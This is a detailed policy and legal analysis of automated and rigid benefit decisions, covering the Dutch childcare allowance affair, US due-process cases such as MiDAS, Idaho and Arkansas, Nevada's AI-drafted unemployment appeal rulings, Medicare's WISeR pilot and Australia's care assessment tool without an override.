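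The office was already investigating parents in groups before 2013, when the tax authority set up a team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF). The team was meant to catch intermediaries who organised large-scale fraud, but in practice the office pursued them by acting against their customers. When the team suspected a childcare agency, the office could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it, sometimes mid-year and before anyone had looked at an individual file. Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed, without figures to support it, that 80% of the parents were in the wrong.

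In the CAF 11 investigation, the office pursued the parents even though the team, after consulting fiscal investigators and prosecutors, had concluded that the agency had committed no fraud. *Omzien in verwondering*, an official advisory report published by the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen in November 2019, called the treatment of these parents institutionally biased. Families suddenly lost money they needed for childcare they were still using.

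The "intent or gross negligence" label determined how the office collected a parent's debt. A parent without the label could get a personal payment plan, under which she paid what she could afford each month for two years. The office then stopped actively collecting the rest, although it could still deduct it from allowances and tax refunds for another three years. A parent with the label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which is 375 euros a month on a debt of 9,000 euros and more than 5,200 on a debt of 125,000. If she fell behind, the office could seize her car or force the sale of her home, and in principle collection had no end date. The label also prevented some people from getting debt counselling.

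The office applied the label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. A later sample suggested that 94% of the labels were unjustified by 2020 standards, because nobody had properly recorded the reason, intent was not evident, or the office had not explained the label to the parent. Often only one official assessed the case. A memo from February 2016 proposed giving the label, without any check, to everyone who owed more than 3,000 euros, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The committee could not establish what happened to the proposal.

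One of these practices could also lead to another. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, describes a family whose allowance the office stopped during 2014. Without it, the family could not pay for childcare from September to December. The office then demanded the year's allowance back because the family had not paid all its childcare costs. The court eventually ruled for the family because they could have paid if the office had not stopped the allowance.

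### How a small shortfall cost a whole year's allowance

The demand in that case depended on the all-or-nothing rule, which produced the largest debts. A parent who could not prove that she had paid every euro of her agreed childcare costs lost the allowance for the whole year.

The law professor Zijlstra, who analysed the case law for the committee, shows how the rule came about. The statutes required a parent to prove what her childcare had cost, and if the office revised an advance downwards, she owed the difference in full. Neither provision denied the whole allowance to a parent who had paid 99% of her costs. The office and the courts added that rule by reading the law as entitling only parents who could prove they had paid all their costs. Any shortfall therefore reduced the entitlement to zero, and the parent had to repay the entire advance.

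They applied the same reasoning to paperwork. A contract with a childminder did not count as a contract unless it gave the hourly price, the yearly hours and the duration. Parents also could not make up a shortfall once they learned of it. In 2013, one parent paid the missing contribution for 2008 and 2009, but the court held that this was too late.

One mother's childcare cost 11,891 euros in 2013. She paid invoices every month, for a total of 11,775.56 euros. Because she was 115.44 euros short, just under 1% of the total, the office set her allowance for the year at zero. The advances she had received were higher than her total costs, so she faced a repayment demand more than a hundred times the shortfall. She would have had to repay some of the money anyway, since the allowance is meant to cover only part of the cost.

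She lost at the district court on both disputed years, according to the government's answers to parliamentary questions in Tweede Kamer (2019). On 24 April 2019 the highest court ruled in her favour. It held that, given such regular payments, so small a gap could not count as a failure to pay, but it did not say that the debt was out of proportion to the mistake. In early 2018 the same court had upheld the loss of a full year's allowance over 190 euros out of 17,062 (1.1%).

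The effect of the rule is easier to calculate from an official example. When the government abandoned the all-or-nothing approach, Staatscourant (2019), the Dutch official gazette, illustrated the new method with a parent whose childcare costs 10,000 euros, who receives 90% of that in advance, and who pays the provider only 9,500 euros.

| | All-or-nothing rule | Rule from December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
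| Costs that count | €0 | €9,500 |
| Allowance due (90%) | €0 | €8,550 |
| To repay from the €9,000 advance | €9,000 | €450 |

In general, a parent with agreed costs *C* who had paid *P* and received a share *s* of her costs had to repay *s* × *C* under the old rule and *s* × (*C* − *P*) under the new one. The old debt was therefore *C*/(*C* − *P*) times the new one, or 20 times in the example. The old rule was perverse because the smaller the parent's mistake, the larger her debt was in relation to it.

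### Why appeals failed at each level

To object, parents first had to find out what they had done wrong, but the committee found that the office did not communicate its decisions clearly. Parents often could not tell which document was missing or why the papers they had sent were not good enough. By the summer of 2019, senior officials knew that a single missing document had been enough to make parents repay several years of allowance. The National Ombudsman had pointed out that the law obliged the office to give parents a second chance to supply documents. At first the office did this only in fraud investigations and intensive checks. It did not extend the practice more widely until 2020, after press reports and more questions from the Ombudsman.

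Parents could next file an objection, the Dutch form of internal review. The office took far too long to handle objections, and the reviewers were not independent of the official who had made the first assessment. The CAF team's weekly reports show that its staff doubted that the parents were honest or could prove their claims. Debt collection continued while parents waited. As late as the summer of 2019, the responsible state secretary agreed not to pause forced collection in the other CAF cases, and he changed his mind that November only under pressure from parliament.

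In March 2017 the office's senior legal specialist wrote a memo that listed the office's mistakes in CAF 11 and recommended compensating the parents. The management team did not follow the advice, and nobody told the state secretary about it. Parliament received the full memo only in late 2020, after committee members had read the crucial passages aloud at a public hearing.

If a parent went to court, she and the judge depended on the office for the case file. The committee found that officials were not guided by openness and completeness when they compiled files for litigation. In several cases they supplied information late, in part or not at all, depending on the legal or political outcome they wanted. Some parents who asked for their own files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. An incomplete file is especially damaging when the dispute is about missing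 proof, because if the office has lost or left out a receipt the parent sent, the file appears to confirm that she never sent it.

The last level was the Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these cases. In 2009 the office had asked the state's own lawyer whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had not paid her contribution. He advised that the office could set a lower amount and should assess each case individually, and called the strict approach of setting it at zero no more than arguable. The office chose the strict approach and sought confirmation from the courts. From 2011 the Division held that the law did not allow the office to reduce what it recovered. In June 2016 it stated explicitly that neither the office nor a court could consider whether the result was proportionate. Zijlstra counted 46 later rulings that cite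 this judgment.

The rulings also influenced the ministers. In 2012 the state secretary, Frans Weekers, wanted parents in one group case to pay only the contribution they had missed. Then the Division upheld full recovery in another case, and his officials told him the law left no other option. The office had asked the court to confirm its reading, then used the confirmation as a reason not to be more lenient.

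The Dutch cases complicate the lesson of Robodebt, where the government kept tribunal rulings away from the public and the higher courts. The Dutch cases did reach a high court, which published its reasons and settled the law for everyone. But the court got the law wrong, so each new ruling made the next parent's appeal harder to win.

### The Council of State changes course

On 23 October 2019 the Division reversed its position. Under the statute, the amount of the allowance depends on the parent's means and the cost of childcare. The Division now read this to mean that the office could grant an allowance for the part of the costs a parent had paid, and that it had to weigh her interests in doing so. The office had defended the old approach as a deterrent, arguing that if parents risked only a correction, they might overstate their costs in the hope that nobody would check. The Division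 accepted that deterrence had some value, but not that it justified taking away the entire allowance from someone who had paid part of the costs.

The relevant wording of the statute had not changed since the earlier rulings. The Division explained in its judgment (published with a commentary by Drahmann and Jongkind, 2020) that the many cases over the years had revealed the severity and scale of the financial consequences. This explanation is candid but uncomfortable, because it means many parents had to lose before the Division treated their losses as evidence. The government introduced proportional calculation on 25 December 2019.

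In a November 2021 report on its own role in the childcare cases, the Division concluded that it had kept to its strict reading of the law for too long. The parliamentary committee had earlier been harsher, writing that administrative judges had neglected their task of protecting individuals and had for years helped sustain a practice that the law did not require.

The new approach has gone further since 2019, but it has limits. In September 2020 the Division held that the office could not disregard a mother's bank transfers to a childcare centre merely because they had no description. In June 2022 it ruled that a full recovery was disproportionate (see the commentary by Jongkind and Drahmann, 2022). But in another ruling, the court would not test a condition in the childcare statute for proportionality (Drahmann and Jongkind, 2021). A parent can therefore still lose under a harsh rule if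 parliament wrote it clearly enough. The office can also still set an allowance at zero when it cannot establish that any childcare took place, as it did in 4,500 cases for 2020.

### Compensation by the end of 2026

About 69,500 parents had applied for redress when registration closed at the end of 2023, and the government has recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. By mid-2026 it had completed nearly all the individual assessments, according to its half-yearly letter to parliament, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (1848.nl, 2026). Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a house or job.

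One way to claim this is through Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. It completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Parents there wait 180 days before anyone takes up their claim, a figure Moinat (2026) put to the government in September in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*.

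Redress has repeated some of the original faults, above all the long waits. In 2026 ministers were still reporting to parliament on their efforts to supply parents with their own files. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reported that in October the cabinet sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps parents and municipalities go through and the deadlines that apply. The bill came nearly seven years after the first compensation payments. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported that the government would not, for now, reassess the files of all the victims' children whom the authorities had placed in care, although it had promised to.

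The redress scheme also compensated parents who were not victims. Seven insiders told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 such parents received 30,000 euros or more, according to a summary in Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for people who had suffered serious harm. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from people who assessed the claims rather than from a new review of the files. If it is roughly right, the redress scheme had an all-or-nothing rule of its own. A parent who just qualified received at least 30,000 euros however small her loss, while one who just missed the threshold received nothing.

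Courts are still widening the group of people who have a claim. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of questions from three members of parliament.

### A failure of law or of algorithms?

Amnesty treats the affair mainly as algorithmic discrimination. It argues that the use of nationality linked foreign origin to suspicion of fraud, and that nobody could properly challenge a self-learning model's output when neither parents nor officials knew the reasons for it. The two parliamentary inquiries put more weight on the law and the people who applied it. The 2020 committee blamed legislators, officials and judges. *Blind voor mens en recht*, the Tweede Kamer's 2024 report from Van Nispen's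 inquiry, similarly concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law. But the 2020 committee's terms of reference excluded blacklists and risk profiles, so its limited discussion of the model is not evidence that the model was unimportant.

The law and the judges account for most of the financial ruin, while the model helps to explain who suffered it. If the office had removed nationality from the model, or had picked applications by lottery, the checks would have fallen more evenly across the population. But each debt would have been just as large, and the parent in the official example would still have owed 9,000 euros. If instead the court had adopted its 2019 reading in 2011, the same parent would have owed 450 euros, although the model would still have singled out foreign parents unfairly. Even before it introduced the model, the office was stopping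 allowances for whole groups and demanding back full years.

Automation still played a larger part than this comparison suggests, because it influenced the statute. In 2004 the Council of State's advisory division, which comments on bills, recommended a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused because it wanted an office with so many payments to work like a machine, and thought exceptions would disrupt it. The officials who later applied the all-or-nothing rule therefore had no such clause to use.

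Appeals eventually overturned the all-or-nothing rule, because every parent who lost a year's allowance could see the debt and complain about it. The nationality indicator was not visible in an individual case, so an appeal limited to the final demand would have left it in place. Establishing how the office had used the indicator required an authority with the power to examine the system.

### Proposals for reform

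The previous government left the substantive reply to the 2024 inquiry to its successor, which gave it that December (Tweede Kamer, *Parlementaire enquête fraudebeleid en dienstverlening*, 2024). Ministers were already working on changes to the General Administrative Law Act, which governs how all Dutch authorities make decisions. A draft bill that went out for consultation in 2023 would give authorities more room to depart from a strict rule when its effect on one person is disproportionate. This would address the main cause of the large debts, whether or not an authority used software.

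In a separate discussion paper, the government asked whether the Act's general duties of care, reasoning and disclosure are sufficient when an algorithm makes or prepares a decision. The Council of State had already partly addressed this in its 2017 AERIUS ruling, which requires authorities to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind partly automated decisions. Such a duty helps a parent only if it also covers the step at which a model selects her for a check.

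In April 2024 the finance ministry asked the data protection authority how European restrictions on fully automated decisions apply to the tools that select tax returns and allowance applications for checking. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). If the law treats selection itself as a decision, a parent gains rights at the stage where the nationality indicator was used. Otherwise she has to wait for a refusal or a debt, and by then the reason for the check may no longer seem relevant.

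The most practical change so far is a redesigned notice that the allowances office began sending parents in June 2026. It includes a detailed overview of the data their allowance is based on. A parent can compare those figures with her invoices and bank statements before the year ends, while she can still pay a missing 115 euros.

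## American benefit cuts and the right to a usable notice

The Dutch parents lost for years because the highest court read a statute harshly. Americans who lose a benefit can also rely on the Constitution, which forbids federal and state governments from taking anyone's property without "due process of law". Since 1970 the Supreme Court has treated benefits that a person qualifies for as property, so an authority must follow a fair procedure to cut them, which includes telling the recipient why. People have used this right against several automated systems. It has worked well against notices that gave a new figure without a reason, but much more slowly against the software that produced the figure.

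### What due process requires before a cut

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City was stopping welfare payments before offering a full hearing. The Court held that the hearing had to come first, because a family with no other income may be unable to buy food, let alone prepare a case, while it waits. The recipient must receive timely notice detailing the reasons for stopping payments, and must be able to confront adverse witnesses and present evidence in person to the decision-maker. The decision-maker must then give reasons and indicate the evidence behind them. Recipients may bring a lawyer, but the state need not provide one.

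Six years later the Court limited this rule in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability payments after officials concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. The Court held that he had no right to a hearing before the payments stopped. He could have one later, with full back payment if he won, and disability payments, unlike welfare, did not depend on being poor. The Court weighed three factors that judges still use:

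1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Roughly, an extra safeguard is due if Δ*p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of a wrongful cut, *L* is the recipient's loss from such a cut and *C* is the cost of the safeguard. Courts don't calculate this, but an invented example shows how the result changes when one program sets many people's budgets. Suppose a program wrongly cuts 10% of care budgets by 4,000 dollars a year, and an expert could find the fault by examining the program for 100,000 dollars. For one recipient, the examination is worth 10% of 4,000 dollars, or 400 dollars, so a court would refuse it. If the program sets budgets for 3,600 people, the same examination prevents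 360 wrongful cuts worth 1.44 million dollars in the first year.

The result therefore depends on whether the court counts one recipient or all of them. *Mathews* allows a court to count them all, since its test considers the risk of error in the general run of cases, but a claimant at an ordinary hearing argues only her own case. A sentence explaining the cut passes the test either way, because it costs very little when the software already holds the factors, and without it the recipient cannot tell what to dispute.

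### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The system compared what claimants and employers reported and treated many mismatches as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it sometimes averaged income, spreading the wages an employer reported for a quarter across the weeks of that quarter.

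A mismatch may show that the agency overpaid someone, but fraud also requires intent. MiDAS inferred intent from a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether the claimant had intentionally given false information. If the claimant chose the wrong answer or did not reply within ten days, the system could automatically find fraud.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. The agency often posted it to the online account they had used to claim benefits, and someone who had gone back to work had little reason to log in. They could miss the notice of the fraud finding in the same way until the 30 days to appeal had passed. Some claimants first learned of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, on top of repayment, so a MiDAS fraud finding over 3,000 dollars in benefits could leave a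 person owing 15,000 before interest.

The agency later re-examined its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It found no fraud in 93% of a first batch of 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. By the end of the review in 2017, it had judged 85% of 40,195 fully automated findings to be wrong, along with 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false, although some of the people accused may still have been overpaid. The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, and a 44% error rate is still a poor result for human review.

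Grant Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency in 2015 on behalf of everyone in their position, alleging that it had violated the due-process clause of the state constitution and collected money unlawfully. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court considered whether the state could owe them damages at all. It held that people can usually sue the state for money when it violates their rights under the Michigan constitution, as the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* explains. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, had filed a brief supporting the claimants. The state settled for 20 million dollars in October 2022. Without a right to damages, a claimant who had gone into debt after the state took her wages could have won her case and received little more than an order for the agency to change its conduct.

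### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's case depended on what a notice has to contain. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in the state receive care at home rather than in an institution. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health programme for people with low incomes, pays for each person's care up to a yearly budget. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, describes how the state set these budgets.

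An assessor visited and filled in a computer form, recording, for instance, whether the person needed "supervision" or "total support" in using the toilet. The software started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. For one plaintiff, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. This gave $30,167.94, before further adjustments for her other needs.

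In July 2011 the state changed the starting sum, the factors and their weights, and many budgets fell. The notices gave the new amount but no reason for the reduction, according to a summary of the later appeal on the legal research site midpage. In their complaint, posted online by the ACLU of Idaho (2019), the plaintiffs alleged cuts of up to 42% and a method that the state itself called secret. A recipient could not tell whether the assessor had recorded fewer needs or the state had allotted less money for the same needs. She might use a doctor's letter to dispute the assessor's record, but she could not use evidence about her own health to dispute a change in the formula.

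Judge Lynn Winmill blocked the cuts and then rejected three versions of the notice. In 2014 the state proposed a notice listing factors that might have affected a participant's budget. Winmill objected that it "does not explain which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget" (The Spokesman-Review, *On Medicaid cuts*, 2014). In a 2015 ruling on the first notice, the federal appeals court agreed that recipients need enough detail to "prepare a responsive defense".

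The third version came close. It had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. But if she had relied on someone else's statement that he could now dress himself, she could tick the box without saying so, and he would not know whose statement to dispute. The judge suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a required explanation for the second.

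A better notice would still have led to a poor appeal. One of two programme managers first reviewed the file and could raise the budget only if "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, and a manager who refused gave no reasons. A hearing officer could later uphold a decision about a person's services or send it back, but could not change the budget. A few points in the booklet in which the assessor scored a person's abilities could change the budget by thousands of dollars, but recipients could not use the booklet at the hearing because the publisher held the copyright and wanted the test kept confidential.

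Some 859 recipients also had no guardian or close relative at home to help them. The department expected their care coordinators to help with appeals but did not specifically pay them for it. When a lawyer asked what the department did to make sure these people's appeals were filed, the manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Winmill applied *Mathews* to each obstacle and found several violations of due process. He weighed the publisher's interest in confidentiality against the risk of an undetected scoring error, and concluded that a protective order and access limited to the relevant pages would address both. He gave the state 90 days to file four plans for opening the booklet to recipients and hearing officers, finding each recipient a competent helper before confirming a cut, defining "health and safety", and improving the software and testing it regularly.

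### What the formula's data showed

The unusual order to test the software followed from what the plaintiffs' lawyers learned once they could examine how the state had built it. The state started with 3,512 records of past recipients and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and others were incomplete or absurd, including one budget of 24 million dollars. That left 733 records the statistical program could use, or 21% of the original set. (The court wrote that 66% went unused, which is correct only as a share of the roughly 2,200 records left after the first 1,300 were removed.) One region was substantially underrepresented.

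The state argued that 733 records were still enough for statistically valid results. Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave 10 to 15% of recipients, or 360 to 540 people, too little. They knew it needed recalibrating every year but had not done it. When recipients could still ask for a human to reconsider their budgets, 62% of the reconsidered budgets went up. That figure probably overstates the tool's overall error rate, because people with the worst budgets were the most likely to ask. It was still a reason to examine the tool, but the state abolished the reconsideration process instead.

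Individual hearings could not have uncovered most of this. A hearing can establish that an assessor ticked the wrong box for one man. But if she ticked the right box and the formula gave it too little weight, his file looks correct, as does everyone else's. Finding that fault requires comparing many files with what those people's care actually cost, or checking the data from which the state derived the weights. The parties therefore agreed on a declaration that recipients and the public may inspect and copy the methods and data, with personal details removed, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho issued its *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) that summer.

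Disclosure helps only if somebody can afford to use it. Winmill awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $400,234 for four years' work and rejected the state's attempt to exclude the hours they had spent investigating the tool. No recipient could have paid that to defend her own budget. The victory has also been slow to change what recipients get. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, the state had still not introduced a fair system years after the 2016 settlement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed things up.

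### Arkansas's care hours

In Arkansas, people with severe physical disabilities successfully challenged a similar formula without showing that it contained a mistake. For about 17 years, nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of help each person got per week with tasks such as dressing and bathing, commonly up to 56 (midpage's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). From 2016, an algorithm sorted people into tiers, each with a fixed number of hours, and nurses could no longer adjust the result. The plaintiffs alleged an average cut of 43% (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2017). They described going without food, staying in soiled clothing and missing treatments.

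They relied on the state's Administrative Procedure Act rather than due process. The Act requires an agency to give public notice before it adopts a rule, and the department's notice had not mentioned the new method. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the cuts. It did not make the plaintiffs go through individual appeals first, because money paid later could not undo the harm.

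This kind of victory covers everybody under the rule, and nobody has to prove an error in the calculation. But the state can cure the defect by publishing a proper notice and then reach the same result, as under the *Chenery* principle. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it had published a proper notice, in a programme serving about 8,800 people, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reported. Legislators approved an emergency rule the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for continuing to use the algorithm, but the state Supreme Court overturned that finding by five votes to two in April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

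### Citron's technological due process

Citron, a law professor, foresaw much of this in *Technological Due Process* (2008), before either state cut anyone's care. The paper made the first systematic proposal for adapting American procedure to automated decisions. Under American law, a person gets notice and a hearing when an agency decides her case, and the public can comment before an agency makes a rule for everyone. Citron argued that software both decides cases and makes rules, without either protection, because programmers change rules when they translate them into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars and imposed unlawful income limits on breast cancer patients.

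For individual cases, she proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, so that the agency can write a meaningful notice. She wanted hearing officers to be trained about automation bias and to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. She also wanted courts applying *Mathews* to count the future errors that one expensive investigation would prevent. To replace the missing public debate over rules, she proposed that agencies publish source code, let outsiders comment on the design, and test the software on hypothetical cases written by independent experts, repeating the tests whenever policy changes. She suggested that agencies avoid automating any policy that had never gone through public rulemaking.

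The Idaho case produced several of the same requirements, although the decision does not cite her. The notice must identify the factors that mattered, the state must test the tool, and, by agreement between the parties, outsiders may inspect the method. Arkansas's courts also enforced public notice of an automated rule, but under an old statute rather than a new theory. Winmill's order in the Idaho case did not require the training she proposed or the written explanation of why an official trusted the computer. Those proposals were easier to overlook when the disputed systems only did arithmetic, but they matter more when a system drafts the reasons for a decision, as one does in Nevada.

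### Nevada's drafts of appeal rulings

Nevada is applying a language model to the unemployment appeal itself. Under the existing process, a referee hears both sides and issues a written ruling within 30 days. The new tool, built on Google's technology, would read the hearing transcript and documents, check the law and draft the ruling for the referee to approve, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals for relevant material, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

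The agency's claims for the tool need caution. The Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported a cut in turnaround times of up to 75%, but in March 2026 the agency was still planning to start using the tool in the coming weeks. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong law and missed documents. The director said his staff had fixed these faults.

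The time savings also depend on the case. The agency told The Nevada Independent that the tool takes 5 minutes to produce a ruling that takes a person between 10 minutes and several hours, and that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. A simple case could therefore take longer than before, unless the referee rushes the review. In a long case the tool could save hours, but largely because the referee would no longer do the reading that helps them notice mistakes.

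The contract requires results that state workers judge correct in 90% of cases. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 appeals would have a wrong draft, and the figure doesn't measure how many of those a referee would catch. The agency could find out by mixing drafts with known errors into referees' work. It could also have some referees decide the same cases without a draft, as Colorado did with its question-writing assistant.

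Claimants need not consent to the use of the tool, and *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, objects that they may not even know about it. An appeal may not correct an error in the draft, since courts generally defer to an agency's findings of fact. TechSpot's *Nevada will use Google's AI to help decide if people should receive* raises the concern that claimants may be unable to overturn a ruling based on the AI's mistake. *Goldberg* requires the decision-maker to state the reasons and evidence for a decision. A referee who signs a draft formally meets this requirement even if she never formed the reasons herself.

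### Medicare's prior authorisation pilot

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is testing the use of AI before it pays for treatment. Its WISeR pilot began on 1 January 2026 and covers selected treatments in New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington until the end of 2031 (DLA Piper, *CMS launches WISeR Model*, 2026). Under the rules in the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025), a doctor can ask for approval before giving one of these treatments. If she doesn't, a private technology company reviews her claim before Medicare pays. The agency has said that licensed clinicians, not machines, will decide on any refusal.

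Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert. This is meant to reward them for stopping unnecessary treatment, but a wrongful refusal can look like the same kind of saving if nobody disputes it. The agency plans to monitor accuracy and requires companies to report how often they reverse a refusal after a doctor resubmits the request. Reversals can reveal errors only when someone resubmits, so the agency would also need to audit a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

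The agency has some evidence that prior authorisation need not harm patients. Evaluators of an earlier scheme for routine ambulance journeys found no increase in emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths, but that scheme did not pay technology companies a share of savings. The reasoning in *Mathews* is also weaker when care is refused before treatment. A later hearing was enough in that case because Eldridge could recover his money, but back payment does not help a patient who went without an operation.

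### Federal rules for high-impact AI

The main federal policy on such uses is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It covers AI used by agencies or on their behalf, and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, those that could significantly affect people. According to a summary in the National Law Review, agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, train staff, provide for human intervention, and offer remedies or appeals to people affected by AI-enabled decisions. An agency must stop using any such system whose risks it cannot adequately reduce.

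This memorandum replaced one the Biden administration issued in 2024. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to the same decade of advocacy by researchers, industry and civil society, which helps explain why so much survived the change of government. The 2024 version told agencies to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. The new minimum practices omit that duty, a loss that matters a good deal for appeals. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the new version also leaves more to each agency, which makes consistent implementation harder.

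The policy also binds only federal agencies, so it would not have covered MiDAS or the Idaho and Arkansas formulas, and it does not cover Nevada's referees. A footnote states that it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a Medicare patient whose refusal never received a proper human review cannot sue under it. She has to use the programme's ordinary appeals or argue, as the Idaho recipients did, that the procedure denied her due process.

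## Australian care assessments that staff cannot override

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set each newly assessed person's funding under Support at Home, which pays for help at home for older Australians. Neither the assessor who interviews the person nor the official who signs the decision may change the result. Arkansas similarly took away its nurses' power to adjust a disabled person's hours of care, but Australia's restriction applies nationwide and is backed by statute.

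### How the tool sets a funding level

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire. An assessor visits or telephones the older person, asks about her health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers. It includes 11 clinically validated tests, such as tests of memory and mobility, which the assessor uses as needed. According to Senate inquiry evidence reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an assessment can take three hours when someone has complex needs, and assessors do about 24% of assessments by telephone. After the assessment, one algorithm assigns a funding class and a separate one assigns a priority category.

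The funding algorithm is "rules-based", in the words of ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers:

1. what the person can and cannot do for herself;
2. how far her present help already meets those needs;
3. "compounding factors", which make her situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.

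The Aged Care Rules 2025, which have legal force, set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations (formulas whose weights come from past data). A claimant with a copy of the Rules could therefore follow most of the reasoning but could not work out her own class.

After the algorithm has run, an assessment delegate, who holds the legal power to decide, approves the services and the class. At the Senate inquiry, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what delegates were for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, called the delegate "a point of check and balance within the assessment" who makes sure the assessor has filled in the tool properly. Atkinson said the human decision is to run the algorithm and confirm that the answers accurately represent the person.

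The delegate therefore vouches for the answers but cannot change the result calculated from them, even on the basis of the assessor's written comments. The form has free-text fields, which Atkinson said assessors use to write the support plan, but the algorithm does not use them. If an assessor writes that a woman's husband does all the lifting and is about to have a hip replaced, the note can influence how she spends her budget but not how large it is.

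### How the override disappeared

An *override* is an official's power to replace a system's result. The tool's designers originally included one. The department began prototyping the tool in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors questioned actors playing older people. From April 2023 the department ran a three-month live trial that produced 22,002 assessments. Atkinson told the senators that assessors could override the result during the trial period.

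The department then asked the consulting firm Taylor Fry whether the trial data were good enough to build on. In its review, which is among the released papers, the firm assessed the data mainly for a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. It called running the system this way for a period prudent. It described the possibility that a human would still make the final funding decision as an important limitation of its opinion. Whether the system could perform well enough without that person was outside the scope of its work.

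The data also had gaps. Fewer than 3% of participants took the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the criteria for them. Assessors seldom used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

Officials told the Senate inquiry that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the override. Assessors do not seem to have heard about the decision until much later. Early departmental guidance had promised them an override, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department planned to publish a revised manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the launch. At about the same time, it drafted talking points for phone calls to the assessment organisations, in which it presented the change as a clarification. If the tool puts a person in class 5 for continuing home support,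 the assessor must accept class 5.

The software still has an override button, which prompts the user for a reason. The manual restricts its use to short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. The department told staff that it would monitor use of the button from 1 November and raise improper use with assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts, at first in a "supportive and educational" way. An assessor who thinks a class is wrong therefore has both a legal and a commercial reason not to change it.

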